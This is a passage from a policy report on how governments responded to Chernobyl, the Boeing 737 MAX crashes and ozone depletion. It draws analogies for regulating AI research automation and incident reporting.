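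The treaty gives no figure for how much radiation "could matter", so the state that had the accident makes the first judgement. *Nuclear Power Safety*, a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, reports that some governments worried this would permit the same delay again. Reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary because most of the nuclear powers did not want to disclose military information.

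The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) lets a state that needs help ask any other party for it, but the other party may refuse. The party that receives the request must promptly decide whether it can help and say on what terms. Parties must also tell the IAEA which experts and equipment they could make available, within the limits of their capabilities. A state that accepts help directs the work on its own territory. It must repay the helper's costs unless the helper offers its services free. It must also protect the foreign staff from prosecution and most legal claims, unless it has opted out of these provisions.

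The two treaties oblige governments to report an accident and to answer a request for help, but neither restricts how a state designs, builds or runs a reactor. If both had been in force that April, Sweden should have heard about the explosion sooner, but the treaties would not have prevented it. They therefore count as binding duties on the ladder of restraint only in a narrow sense.

The 1986 conventions on nuclear accident notification and emergency assistance also turned existing advice into law. The drafters could start from voluntary guidelines that the IAEA had already published on both subjects. Hungary's delegate told the IAEA conference in September that it was sad that the world had needed a major accident to reach even a preliminary consensus.

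### Slower agreements on safety

After the accident, some IAEA members wanted mandatory safety standards for reactors, with compliance checked by international inspectors. Many others, including the United States, objected. According to the GAO, they argued that such a system would infringe national sovereignty, cost too much and do little good, and the Americans feared that countries would settle on the lowest standard acceptable to all.

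The industry acted first. In May 1989 reactor operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded WANO, the international body modelled on INPO. Its plant reviews are confidential, like INPO's, and no government enforces its recommendations.

Governments took until June 1994 to adopt the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which came into force in October 1996. Parties must license their nuclear plants and keep the regulator separate from bodies that promote nuclear power, which the Soviet Union had not done. They must also review the safety of existing plants and make any reasonably practicable improvements. If a plant cannot be brought up to standard, the treaty says that plans "should" be made to close it, though a government may consider its energy needs in deciding when. The treaty provides no inspectors or penalties, but every three years the parties submit reports on their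 own compliance and question one another about them.

Governments took five months to adopt a duty to warn and more than eight years to adopt a general duty to keep reactors safe.

### Countries that stopped and countries that carried on

National governments could go further than the treaties, and Italy went furthest. In November 1987 Italians voted on three questions about nuclear power, and between 72% and 81% of valid votes went against the industry on each. The votes removed the government's power to overrule towns that refused a plant, ended payments to towns that accepted one, and barred the state electricity company from nuclear projects abroad. None of the questions was about closing the reactors, but by 1990 the government had permanently closed the country's last ones and abandoned a large plant under construction at Montalto di Castro. The halt was relatively cheap because reactors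 had supplied less than 5% of Italy's electricity and the country could import power, much of it from French reactors.

France, which got about 70% of its electricity from reactors, connected about 20 more to the grid after the accident. Most were already under construction. Japan went from just over 30 reactors in 1986 to 54 by early 2011.

According to Wikipedia's *RBMK*, the Soviet Union cancelled nine unfinished RBMK reactors but started up two others after 1986. The undamaged reactors at Chernobyl went back into service, and the last of them ran until 2000. Russia still had seven RBMKs operating in April 2024, all with safety modifications.

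Ukraine's parliament banned new nuclear plants in 1990 but lifted the ban in 1993, which suggests that closeness to a disaster does not reliably predict how long restraint lasts. The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown* attributes the size of the 1989 anti-nuclear protests partly to anger at Soviet rule. After independence, Ukraine badly needed electricity, and it came to rely on reactors for more than half its supply.

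The accident slowed nuclear growth worldwide without stopping it. Qian (2023), in *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, found that the slowdown came mainly from longer construction delays in democracies and was stronger in those with large fossil fuel reserves. Qian sees this as evidence that rival energy companies used their political influence. The delays also kept older, less safe plants running longer, so restraint on building new reactors may have made the existing fleet more dangerous.

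A country could also stop its nuclear power program without an accident to prompt it. In 1978, before Three Mile Island, Austrians voted by a margin of about one percentage point not to open their only finished nuclear plant, at Zwentendorf.

### Fukushima as a comparison

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut power to its cooling systems, causing three reactors to melt down. The accident received the same rating as Chernobyl, the highest on the international scale for nuclear events. This time the IAEA's members produced only a non-binding action plan. Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety to tighten its reactor requirements, but in 2015 the parties settled for a non-binding declaration.

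Some national responses were much stronger. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some. Germany took its oldest reactors offline within days, and that summer its parliament voted to close the rest by the end of 2022. An energy crisis postponed the last closures to April 2023. German experts had found the country's plants better protected against flooding and loss of power than Fukushima's, so the decision did not rest on a newly discovered fault. The accident led Germany back to an earlier policy. It had passed a phase-out law in 2002, and Angela Merkel's government had postponed the closures only a few months before the accident. Construction continued elsewhere, and *The Nuclear Renaissance* (2020) reports that more than sixty reactors were being built after Fukushima.

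Why did Chernobyl lead to treaties when Fukushima did not? An essay in The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics, emphasises three conditions: an existing agency that both sides trusted, a clear culprit, and harm that crossed borders. It also mentions favourable politics and ready solutions. The three nuclear accidents allow a rough test:

| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima |
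|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA already existed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Source of the radiation was clear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Serious contamination of other countries | No | Yes | No |
| A treaty already required early warning | No | No | Yes |
| New treaty within a year | No | Yes | No |

Harm across borders fits the pattern, but the most obvious gap in international law had been filled by 2011, which might equally explain why Fukushima produced no treaty. The other two conditions were present in every case, so the comparison cannot show whether they mattered.

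The case for the IAEA's importance depends on what would have happened without it. The Option Space points out that the Soviet Union was already a member and that the agency had nuclear experts and treaty lawyers, whereas governments spent nine years negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. This is a good argument that the IAEA sped up negotiations, although the Law of the Sea convention covered far more. To show why attribution matters, the essay cites COVID-19, whose disputed origin soured relations between governments. The pandemic treaty took over three years to negotiate, but it too covered much more than early warning.

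Chernobyl itself provides a harder test of the three conditions, because the proposal for compulsory reactor standards failed despite having the same agency behind it, the same culprit and the same fallout over Europe. Governments gave up very little by promising to warn their neighbours, but compulsory standards would have given outsiders a say over their reactors. The three conditions may explain how quickly governments agreed in 1986, but how much they had to give up under each proposal better explains what they were willing to accept.

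## Air crashes and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators can ground every aircraft of a type within hours, and they regularly order repairs to faults that have never hurt anyone. In the United States, these powers belong to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Congress created after a mid-air collision. Sixty years later, the FAA projected that a flaw in the new Boeing 737 MAX would cause about 15 fatal crashes, but it allowed the aircraft to keep flying until there was another crash.

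### The Grand Canyon collision

On 30 June 1956 a TWA airliner and a United airliner left Los Angeles three minutes apart. About an hour and a half later they collided at 21,000 feet over the Grand Canyon. All 128 people on board died, more than in any earlier airline accident.

The controllers had followed the rules of the time. They refused the TWA captain's request to climb to 21,000 feet because the United flight was at that height. The captain then asked to fly 1,000 feet above the clouds, and they agreed, but the clouds were high enough that this put the aircraft at 21,000 feet anyway. Over most of the country, pilots in clear air were responsible for seeing and avoiding other aircraft. A controller in Salt Lake City knew that both flights were at the same height and were expected to cross the same line at the same minute, but had no duty to warn them.

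Officials already knew that the system could not cope with the traffic. In December 1955 a committee under the financier William Harding had told the Eisenhower administration that the need for better air traffic management was critical. Eisenhower responded by appointing Edward Curtis, a Kodak executive and former general, to plan a new system. This response counts as an inquiry on the ladder of restraint.

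In May 1957, 11 months after the Grand Canyon collision, Curtis recommended an independent federal aviation agency. Congress set up a temporary board that summer. In the spring of 1958 two more collisions, both between an airliner and a military jet, killed 61 people. Eisenhower signed the Federal Aviation Act on 23 August 1958, about 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. The act gave a single agency the power to make safety rules and to control airspace that civil and military aircraft shared. Much of the proposal came from an inquiry that predated the Grand Canyon collision, but it took several crashes to get it passed. The case fits Kingdon's account of a window opening for people who have a plan ready.

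### A sensor, a piece of software and 189 deaths

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s, which made the nose more likely to pitch up in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. A sensor on the fuselage measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle was too large, MCAS tilted the horizontal part of the tail to push the nose down.

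MCAS relied on one such sensor at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down in ordinary flight, and could do so again after the pilots corrected it. Most pilots had never heard of the system, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's agreement.

On 29 October 2018 Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that the same malfunction had occurred on the aircraft's flight the day before. An extra pilot travelling in the cockpit had helped that crew work out that they should switch off the motor that moved the tail. They landed safely but did not report the problem fully, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. They had survived a precursor to the accident, as the operators at Davis-Besse had, but the next crew learned too little from it.

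On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency airworthiness directive, a binding order to airlines. It required them to tell pilots how to recover if the tail wrongly pushed the nose down, but it did not mention MCAS.

### The projection of 15 crashes

FAA engineers then estimated the remaining danger with their standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) sets out its basic formula:

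*fleet risk = expected number of malfunctions × chance that a malfunction ends in disaster × severity*

For the main estimate, engineers add up the malfunctions they expect over the fleet's remaining life and account for severity, which is the share of the people exposed who die. The result is roughly the number of fatal accidents to expect if nobody fixes the fault.

FAA engineers completed the 737 MAX analysis on 3 December 2018. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), the final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, gives the main inputs. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives the results more precisely.

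| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Eventual size of the fleet | 4,800 aircraft |
| Life of the fleet | About 30 years |
| Crews who would fail to respond correctly | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths in each crash | Everyone on board, plus 5 people on the ground for every 100 on board |
| **Projected crashes without a fix** | **15.4** |
| **Projected deaths** | **2,921** |

If only one malfunction in 100 ends in a crash, 15.4 crashes imply about 1,500 malfunctions, or roughly one for every three aircraft over the life of the fleet. The FAA therefore expected MCAS to malfunction fairly often and relied on pilots to prevent a crash 99 times out of 100.

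The record up to that point did not support the engineers' assumption that a directive about a procedure would cut the failure rate to 1%. MCAS had misfired on two known flights, both by the same Lion Air aircraft, and one of the two crews had lost control. Two flights are a tiny sample, however, and neither crew had the directive.

Boeing had evidence that should have raised the estimate. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and described the result as "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots will recognise and react to this kind of failure in four seconds. Boeing recorded this in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA. According to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said the FAA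 had concluded that 99 crews out of 100 could react successfully within 10 seconds.

Guesses of this kind were common. Robert Jones, a former FAA engineer, told The Columbian about another TARAM analysis that required an estimate of how likely a pilot was to fail to respond. He asked several FAA pilots, whose answers varied hugely, and settled on 1 in 100. AVweb reports that the Department of Transportation's inspector general later criticised the FAA for lacking usable data on how pilots react.

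No plausible guess about pilots would have made the fault acceptable under the FAA's guidelines, though the guess mattered more for other decisions. The guidelines call for corrective action if a passenger fleet's projected risk exceeds 0.02 fatal accidents over its remaining life. The 737 MAX's projected risk was 770 times that threshold, and it would still have been about 75 times the threshold if only one crew in 1,000 had failed.

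How long the aircraft could safely fly before the repair was another matter. The FAA expected Boeing to have a fix by July 2019. A rough calculation shows what the projection implied for the seven months until then, if about 400 aircraft were flying on average and the risk was spread evenly over 4,800 aircraft for 30 years each:

| Crews who fail to respond correctly | Projected crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash before the expected fix |
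|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.25% |
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 22% |

If aircraft served for less than 30 years on average, the chances in the last column would be higher. Still, the middle row helps explain how officials could think they had time despite a projection of 15 crashes. The projection gave them little reason to ground the fleet unless they doubted the figure for pilots, and nothing in the method gave them cause to doubt it. The National Academies found that the FAA's guidance called only for a single best estimate of risk, with no range.

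### Why the aircraft kept flying

Steve Dickson, who took over the FAA in August 2019, has said that the agency did the analysis to decide how quickly Boeing should have to repair MCAS. By his account, the analysis was not meant to decide whether to ground the aircraft. The FAA had already issued its directive and decided that a permanent fix would require a design change. Boeing told FlightGlobal that its own TARAM analysis agreed with the FAA's, and that the FAA's review board for safety problems had judged the directive and Boeing's guidance to airlines sufficient until the new software was ready.

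The FAA's procedures did not link the projection to a grounding either. Engineers present their results to the review board, which can recommend an emergency directive, a slower rule or no action. Only the FAA Administrator can ground a type of aircraft. The National Academies argued that this decision should not depend on a fixed threshold, and that the Administrator must therefore see and understand the most serious results. It is unclear whether the Administrator did so in 2018. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of safety, told investigators, "I'm not familiar with the details of it." The agency would not tell the House committee which other senior officials had known about the projection.

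Bahrami also defended the decision on its merits, arguing that pilots are part of the system and regulators rely on them to do certain things. In February 2019, Bahrami and other FAA officials briefed DeFazio on the Lion Air crash and called it a "one-off". An official draft review that month found that Boeing had complied with the rules. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes.

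At a hearing in December 2019, Dickson said that the FAA had not known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it did the analysis. This defence is weak, because Dickson later acknowledged in writing that after the accident the FAA knew a faulty sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down, and the analysis was about that fault. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the House report, and its tone is accusatory, but on this point it relies on the FAA's own answers.

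Psychological research suggests that officials take a rare danger more seriously when they read its probability and the size of the possible loss than when they rely on experience. FAA staff had both figures, a projection of thousands of deaths, and a recent crash that made the danger vivid. They still chose a notice to pilots, the most convenient measure that seemed adequate.

### The second crash and the groundings

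On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. A sensor had failed and MCAS had pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the tail's motor, as the directive the FAA was relying on told them to, but at that speed the force of the air was too great for them to move the tail by hand. American and French investigators later argued that the crew had also let the aircraft fly too fast.

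China was the first major country to ground the 737 MAX, on 11 March. By the next day regulators in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Ireland, Malaysia, Mongolia, Oman and Singapore had followed, and the EU's aviation agency then extended the ban across the union. Canada grounded the plane on the morning of 13 March. The United States did so that afternoon, 135 days after the Lion Air crash and 100 days after FAA engineers finished their projection.

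The FAA spent those three days defending the aircraft. On the evening of 12 March its acting head, Dan Elwell, said its review had found "no systemic performance issues". Some of the agency's own engineers disagreed, according to *FAA headquarters initially overrode its own engineers' 737 Max grounding recommendation*, Wallace's CNN report on the inspector general's findings. Engineers in the office that oversaw Boeing saw similarities between the crashes and recommended a grounding. One drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the FAA's standard. Managers did not review it because it lacked detailed flight data.

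Boeing supplied stronger evidence on the morning of 13 March. Its staff showed Bahrami the two aircraft's flight paths laid over each other. They also described a part from the crash site which suggested the wing flaps had been up, the only position in which MCAS works. Bahrami went to Elwell's office and said they needed to ground the fleet.

Most foreign regulators had grounded the aircraft without this evidence. They treated two similar crashes of a new aircraft type within five months as reason enough to stop flights until someone could show that the plane was safe. The FAA wanted proof of a common cause before grounding the plane. According to HSToday, the inspector general found that the FAA had followed its usual process for assessing risk after an accident. That finding suggests that the main fault lay in the process, which let the aircraft fly while the evidence was incomplete.

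### The grounding and the law of 2020

The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) records that investigations identified seven safety issues that contributed to the crashes. Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. Boeing employees had long done much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The Act gave the FAA more control over such employees and banned managers from putting undue pressure on them. It also required manufacturers to disclose details of critical systems like MCAS. It commissioned the National Academies' review of TARAM at the urging of Tarek Milleron, whose niece died in the second crash. The FAA refused to discuss its 2018 analysis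 with the reviewers.

The law came about 26 months after the Lion Air crash, almost exactly the lag between the Grand Canyon collision and the Federal Aviation Act. An existing regulator could ground the aircraft quickly once officials were convinced, but Congress acted no faster than it had after the Grand Canyon collision.

### Reports of near misses

American regulators also look for dangers that have not yet killed anyone, and again an accident persuaded them to start. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood similar instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for passing the warning to TWA's pilots.

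The FAA set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots did not trust the FAA with reports of their own mistakes because it could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally does not penalise pilots for an unintentional violation if they report it within 10 days. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have filed about two million reports.

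These reports are now part of a larger body of data. In 2007 the FAA and the industry began to pool information in a shared system, which the National Academies describe as drawing on 104 sources. These include flight recorder data, crews' voluntary reports and records of failed parts. Manufacturers must also report certain defects directly to the FAA. FAA engineers filter these reports for hazards, assess the risk and take serious cases to the same kind of board that considered the 737 MAX. If the board decides a condition is unsafe, the agency can order airlines to correct it.

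The National Academies found that the shared data system did not cover flights worldwide and that engineers sometimes waited months for data. After retirements, the FAA had only one recognised expert left in TARAM, its method for assessing risk in transport airplanes.

Still, a measurement can be enough to prompt a binding order. In 2015, laboratory tests showed that a Boeing 787 could lose all its main electrical power if its generators' control units stayed on for 248 days. A software counter in each unit would overflow, and all the units would shut down together. No 787 had lost power this way in flight, but the FAA ordered airlines to switch the power off and on again at regular intervals, without waiting for public comment.

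This order imposed a binding duty based on data alone, so regulators do not always need an incident before they act. But the decision was about as easy as such decisions can be, because engineers could calculate the day of failure, nobody disputed the danger, and the remedy cost airlines very little. Grounding the 737 MAX, by contrast, would have cost Boeing and its customers billions of dollars and would have been based on an estimate about pilots.

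The FAA's best-known recent groundings of airliners all followed incidents, but not always fatal ones:

| Event | Deaths | Time until the US grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fire on a parked 787 in Boston, January 2013 | 0 | 9 days |
| Lion Air crash, October 2018 | 189 | 135 days |
| Ethiopian Airlines crash, March 2019 | 157 | 3 days |
| Panel blown out of a 737-9 over Oregon, January 2024 | 0 | 1 day |

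In 2024, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them, and it refused to let Boeing increase 737 MAX production (FAA, 2024). As Slovic's work on accidents as signals would suggest, the number of deaths is a poor predictor of how regulators respond. After the Lion Air crash, officials could blame a foreign crew and believed a notice would prevent another accident. A burning battery or a missing panel pointed to the aircraft itself, and the FAA could not fix either problem by giving pilots a new procedure. By 2024, officials also remembered the events of 2019.

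### What aviation regulators have that AI regulators lack

The FAA gained its legal powers and reporting systems because of accidents, but it can now use them without waiting for another one. AI does not yet meet the conditions this arrangement depends on, though supporters of AI regulation might hope to build the same arrangement before accidents occur.

Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year in aircraft of a few dozen types. A cracked part in one aircraft is a good reason to inspect the others, and engineers can work out how often the part fails. TARAM's guidelines start from a known average risk to American airline passengers, about one fatal injury per 100 million hours of flying. People use AI systems far more often than they fly, but developers replace their models within months, and an old model's failure rate may be a poor guide to the new one's. Research automation takes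 place inside a handful of laboratories, so outsiders have very few comparable cases to count.

AI also has no agreed counterpart to the formula's middle term, the chance that a malfunction ends in disaster. No record of past cases links the share of research that AI carries out to a probability of harm. For the 737 MAX, this term was a guess about a well-understood emergency that pilots could practise in a simulator, and it still badly misled officials. A regulator that had to estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion would have much less evidence to use.

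The difference in legal power is easier to remedy. The FAA can ground a fleet with an emergency order that takes effect immediately. No US agency has a comparable general power over AI models, and AI incidents are reported far less consistently than aviation incidents. A legislature could create such a power and require incident reporting without settling any scientific question.

Regulators would still depend on companies for much of their information. The inspector general's audit of the 737 MAX, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that the system of using Boeing's staff for certification did not ensure their independence. The results of the simulator test that might have changed the FAA's estimate stayed in Boeing's files for six years before the first crash. AI laboratories also hold most of the figures on research automation, so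 a regulator with the power to halt a model could misjudge the risk, as the FAA did, if it saw only what the laboratory chose to share.

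## The ozone layer, where measurements came first

Regulators have also acted on evidence far less certain than the laboratory tests of the Boeing 787. In 1978 American regulators banned chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a profitable group of chemicals, from most spray cans because of a theory that they damaged the ozone layer. Nobody reported a hole in the layer until seven years later. In 1987 governments agreed to halve the use of CFCs, although scientists had not yet settled whether they had caused the hole. No older case is stronger evidence that governments can act before a disaster.

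### The chemistry

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, corrode metal or poison people, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, insulating foam and, above all, aerosol sprays. In the early 1970s the British scientist James Lovelock measured traces of them in the air and worked out that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still there. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, set out to find where the CFCs would end up.

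They published their answer in June 1974. CFCs hardly react with anything in the lower atmosphere and do not wash out in rain, so over decades they drift up to the stratosphere, where a thin layer of ozone absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. At that height the light is strong enough to split a CFC molecule and release a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

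The chlorine atom pulls an oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, then passes it to a free oxygen atom. The ozone has become ordinary oxygen, and the chlorine can react again. One chlorine atom can destroy up to 10,000 ozone molecules before another reaction removes it, according to *Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, a talk by Albritton, an American government scientist who advised the Montreal negotiators.

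Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If production stayed level, concentrations would rise to between 10 and 30 times those of the early 1970s. Scientists could measure CFC production and the build-up in the air, but the loss of ozone was still a prediction.

### The aerosol ban of 1978

Some companies acted before the federal government did. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of sprays, announced that it would stop using CFCs, and Oregon banned them in aerosols the same month. DuPont, which had more than half of American production capacity, asked officials to wait two or three years for more research.

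In September 1976, a National Academy of Sciences report supported the hypothesis but advised the government to put off regulation, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. American agencies proposed a phase-out the next month anyway. In November, by contrast, the British minister Denis Howell told Parliament that the report agreed closely with his department's position that more research had to come first (Hansard 1976).

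Congress then lowered the standard of proof. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the ozone layer and so endanger public health, without proving that it had done so. In March 1978, three years and nine months after the hypothesis appeared, the EPA and two other agencies banned CFCs as propellants in all but "essential" sprays, such as some inhalers.

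The ban cut the use of CFCs in American aerosols by about 95%, which removed nearly half of the country's total consumption, according to the Federal Register (1993). Part of that fall came before the ban took effect. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) puts emissions from aerosols at 511 million pounds in 1973 and about 300 million in 1977, a drop of some 40%. Other propellants and simple pumps worked well enough for most products, so replacing CFCs was cheap.

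Still, the agencies halted a major use of a product, and no incident had prompted them. All four conditions of the rival hypothesis held: university chemists had warned of the danger, the Academy had backed their chemistry, a remedy existed, and the agencies had the legal power to act.

Refrigerators and foam had no such easy remedy, and the measurements had much less effect there. In April 1980, after the Academy predicted an eventual ozone loss of about 16%, *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons* (Blum, 1980) announced an EPA proposal to cap all American CFC production at its 1979 level. The Academy then lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4% in its 1982 and 1983 reports, which weakened the case for the cap. The new Reagan administration also had little interest in regulation, and the cap was never adopted.

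### From Vienna to London

The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had been working on an international response since 1977. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed its members to cooperate on research and monitoring. It set no limits on CFCs, but the conference authorised UNEP to start negotiating a protocol that might. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out that this happened two months before the ozone hole became public.

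| Date | Step | What scientists knew about ozone loss |
|---|---|---|
| March 1978 | US bans most CFC aerosols | Predicted, not observed |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention, with no limits on CFCs | Models predicted small losses for at least a decade |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole | Large spring losses, cause unproven |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol: CFCs to fall by half | Cause of the hole still disputed |
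| March 1988 | Scientific panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere | CFCs and related chemicals identified as the cause |
| June 1990 | London revisions: CFCs to end by 2000 | Cause settled |

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the late 1950s. From the mid-1970s the readings fell every spring, when the Sun returned. By October 1983 they were below 200 Dobson units, equivalent to a layer of pure ozone less than two millimetres thick at sea-level pressure and 0°C. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported the decline and suggested chlorine as the cause. Estimates of the fall depend on the years compared. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later put it at about 40% since the 1960s, while *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon,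 Garcia and colleagues, gives about 30%.

None of the standard models had predicted the ozone hole. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) says that satellites had missed it because their computers were programmed to reject readings so far below the models' predictions. This popular account is probably too simple. According to RealClimate (2017), staff at the South Pole had read the wrong channels on their instrument in late 1983, and the faulty figures slowed NASA's reporting. NASA's satellite record, published in August 1986, confirmed the British findings.

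Scientists disagreed about the cause for another two years. Bowman (1986) argued that changes in the circulation of the stratosphere had contributed to the decline, and others suspected nitrogen compounds produced by solar activity. An expedition answered the question in August and September 1987, when it flew instruments through the hole and found high levels of chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. In the extreme cold of the polar winter, reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles had turned chlorine into forms that attack ozone once sunlight returns. Molina and Rowland had considered only reactions between gases.

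The first results came out about two weeks after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

### Was the hole a warning shot?

Benedick told the Senate that the treaty "was not a response to harmful developments or events". He said that most scientists regarded the ozone hole as an anomaly, and that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. Albritton likewise said in his talk that scientists had not agreed on what the hole or the recent ozone trends meant, so neither was "put on the table" as a reason for the treaty. In *The Battle of Montreal*, Militello (2019) calls the effect of the British discovery of the hole on the negotiations negligible and gives more credit to American researchers and UNEP.

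Robert Reinstein, who negotiated the control measures for the same American delegation, remembered it differently. In an oral history published by ADST, which records diplomats' recollections, he called the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations". Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, a study of DuPont's role, argue that the hole was a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one. They write that a frightening picture of a hole drew attention that a declining trend never could have. Physics Today's *The Antarctic ozone hole* calls the losses a "vivid backdrop".

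These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the negotiators could all have had the Antarctic ozone loss in mind even though it was not part of the official argument. That argument rested on forecasts. Albritton and his colleagues told the negotiators that if CFC emissions kept growing by 3% a year, the world would lose about 10% of its ozone in less than 75 years. A freeze would hold the average loss to 2% or less. But even with a freeze, the models predicted a loss of up to 7% at 60° north, the latitude of Oslo and Helsinki, which is well outside natural variation. This forecast, which did not depend on the findings from Antarctica, was a reason to cut emissions rather than just freeze them.

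The timing suggests that the hole added urgency. Before it became known, the United States wanted other countries to copy its aerosol ban. By November 1986 it was proposing to cut all CFC production by 95%, according to Meadows, an environmental scientist who was writing during the negotiations. But in those eighteen months, CFC production had also been growing again as refrigeration and foam made up for the lost aerosol sales, and a large international assessment had appeared. The record is thin, and it is hard to say how much of the shift the hole explains. Most likely, governments would have signed some protocol without the hole, but it would have come later or been weaker.

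The ozone hole cannot explain the aerosol ban of 1978 or the mandate of March 1985, which both came earlier. The Option Space overlooks these steps when it treats the hole as the warning shot that ended ten years of successful lobbying against regulation. The warning came from a measurement rather than an incident like Chernobyl, since nobody was known to have been hurt. The people who took the measurement had been recording the same quantity for almost thirty years, and it became a warning shot because the number fell so far.

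Evidence of damage did push governments further. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969, with larger losses in winter, and that CFCs and related chemicals were to blame. Governments had already agreed to halve CFCs based on a forecast, and in 1990 they agreed to end them.

### Why governments could agree

UNEP gave the negotiators a forum that already had a mandate, so a proposal was well advanced when Kingdon's policy window opened. The negotiators also benefited from using an assessment that about 150 scientists from several countries had worked on, because no delegation could easily dismiss it as another country's science.

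DuPont's change of position mattered at least as much. In 1980 the company had helped found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobby of producers and users, to resist the EPA. In September 1986 the Alliance endorsed international limits, and DuPont followed. The company's scientists had just rerun the forecasts with higher production figures and found significant ozone losses in almost every scenario.

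DuPont said that it had followed the science, but Maxwell and Briscoe think money mattered too. The aerosol ban had left American producers with spare capacity and thin margins, while European companies went on selling CFCs for sprays. DuPont expected strict rules at home anyway, and a treaty would bind its foreign rivals as well. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times the price of the main CFCs, so customers would not buy them unless governments restricted the old chemicals.

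DuPont had identified candidates for these substitutes in the late 1970s but then stopped funding the research, and in 1986 the industry thought it needed about five more years to develop them. The treaty made the work worth finishing. Customers could afford the higher price because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

American leadership was less secure than it looks in retrospect. Some officials in the Reagan administration tried to reverse the country's position in 1987, and opponents of controls suggested that people could wear hats and sunglasses instead. The ridicule that followed helped supporters of controls, and Reagan himself confirmed the country's support for strong controls. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States was serving its own interests, because a cost-benefit analysis confined to the country favoured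 the treaty.

The negotiators also made it expensive to stay out. Members could not trade in the chemicals with countries that refused to join, and were later to restrict trade in products containing them. Reinstein says the aim was to show countries such as South Korea that they could not profit by selling cheap refrigerators made with the old chemicals. Every country eventually joined, and members never had to impose the restrictions. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund to help them pay.

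Finally, the protocol required regular scientific reviews and scheduled the first new round of decisions for 1990. Governments that doubted the forecasts could accept a 50% cut without committing to more, and those that wanted a ban could ask for one again in 1990.

### What carries over to capability metrics

The share of AI research done by AI systems is more like the CFC production figures of 1974 than the Halley Bay ozone readings, because it measures a possible cause of harm rather than the harm itself. Nobody has decades of readings of something valuable that research automation is using up, and it is not obvious what those readings would measure.

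The evidence linking cause to harm is also much weaker for AI. Chemists could test the chlorine reactions in a laboratory and calculate how freezing or cutting CFC production would affect the ozone over Oslo. They got important things wrong, including failing to predict the ozone hole, but they broadly agreed that chlorine would deplete ozone. AI researchers have no such agreement about an intelligence explosion, and no model can estimate how much the danger would fall if AI laboratories automated half as much of their research.

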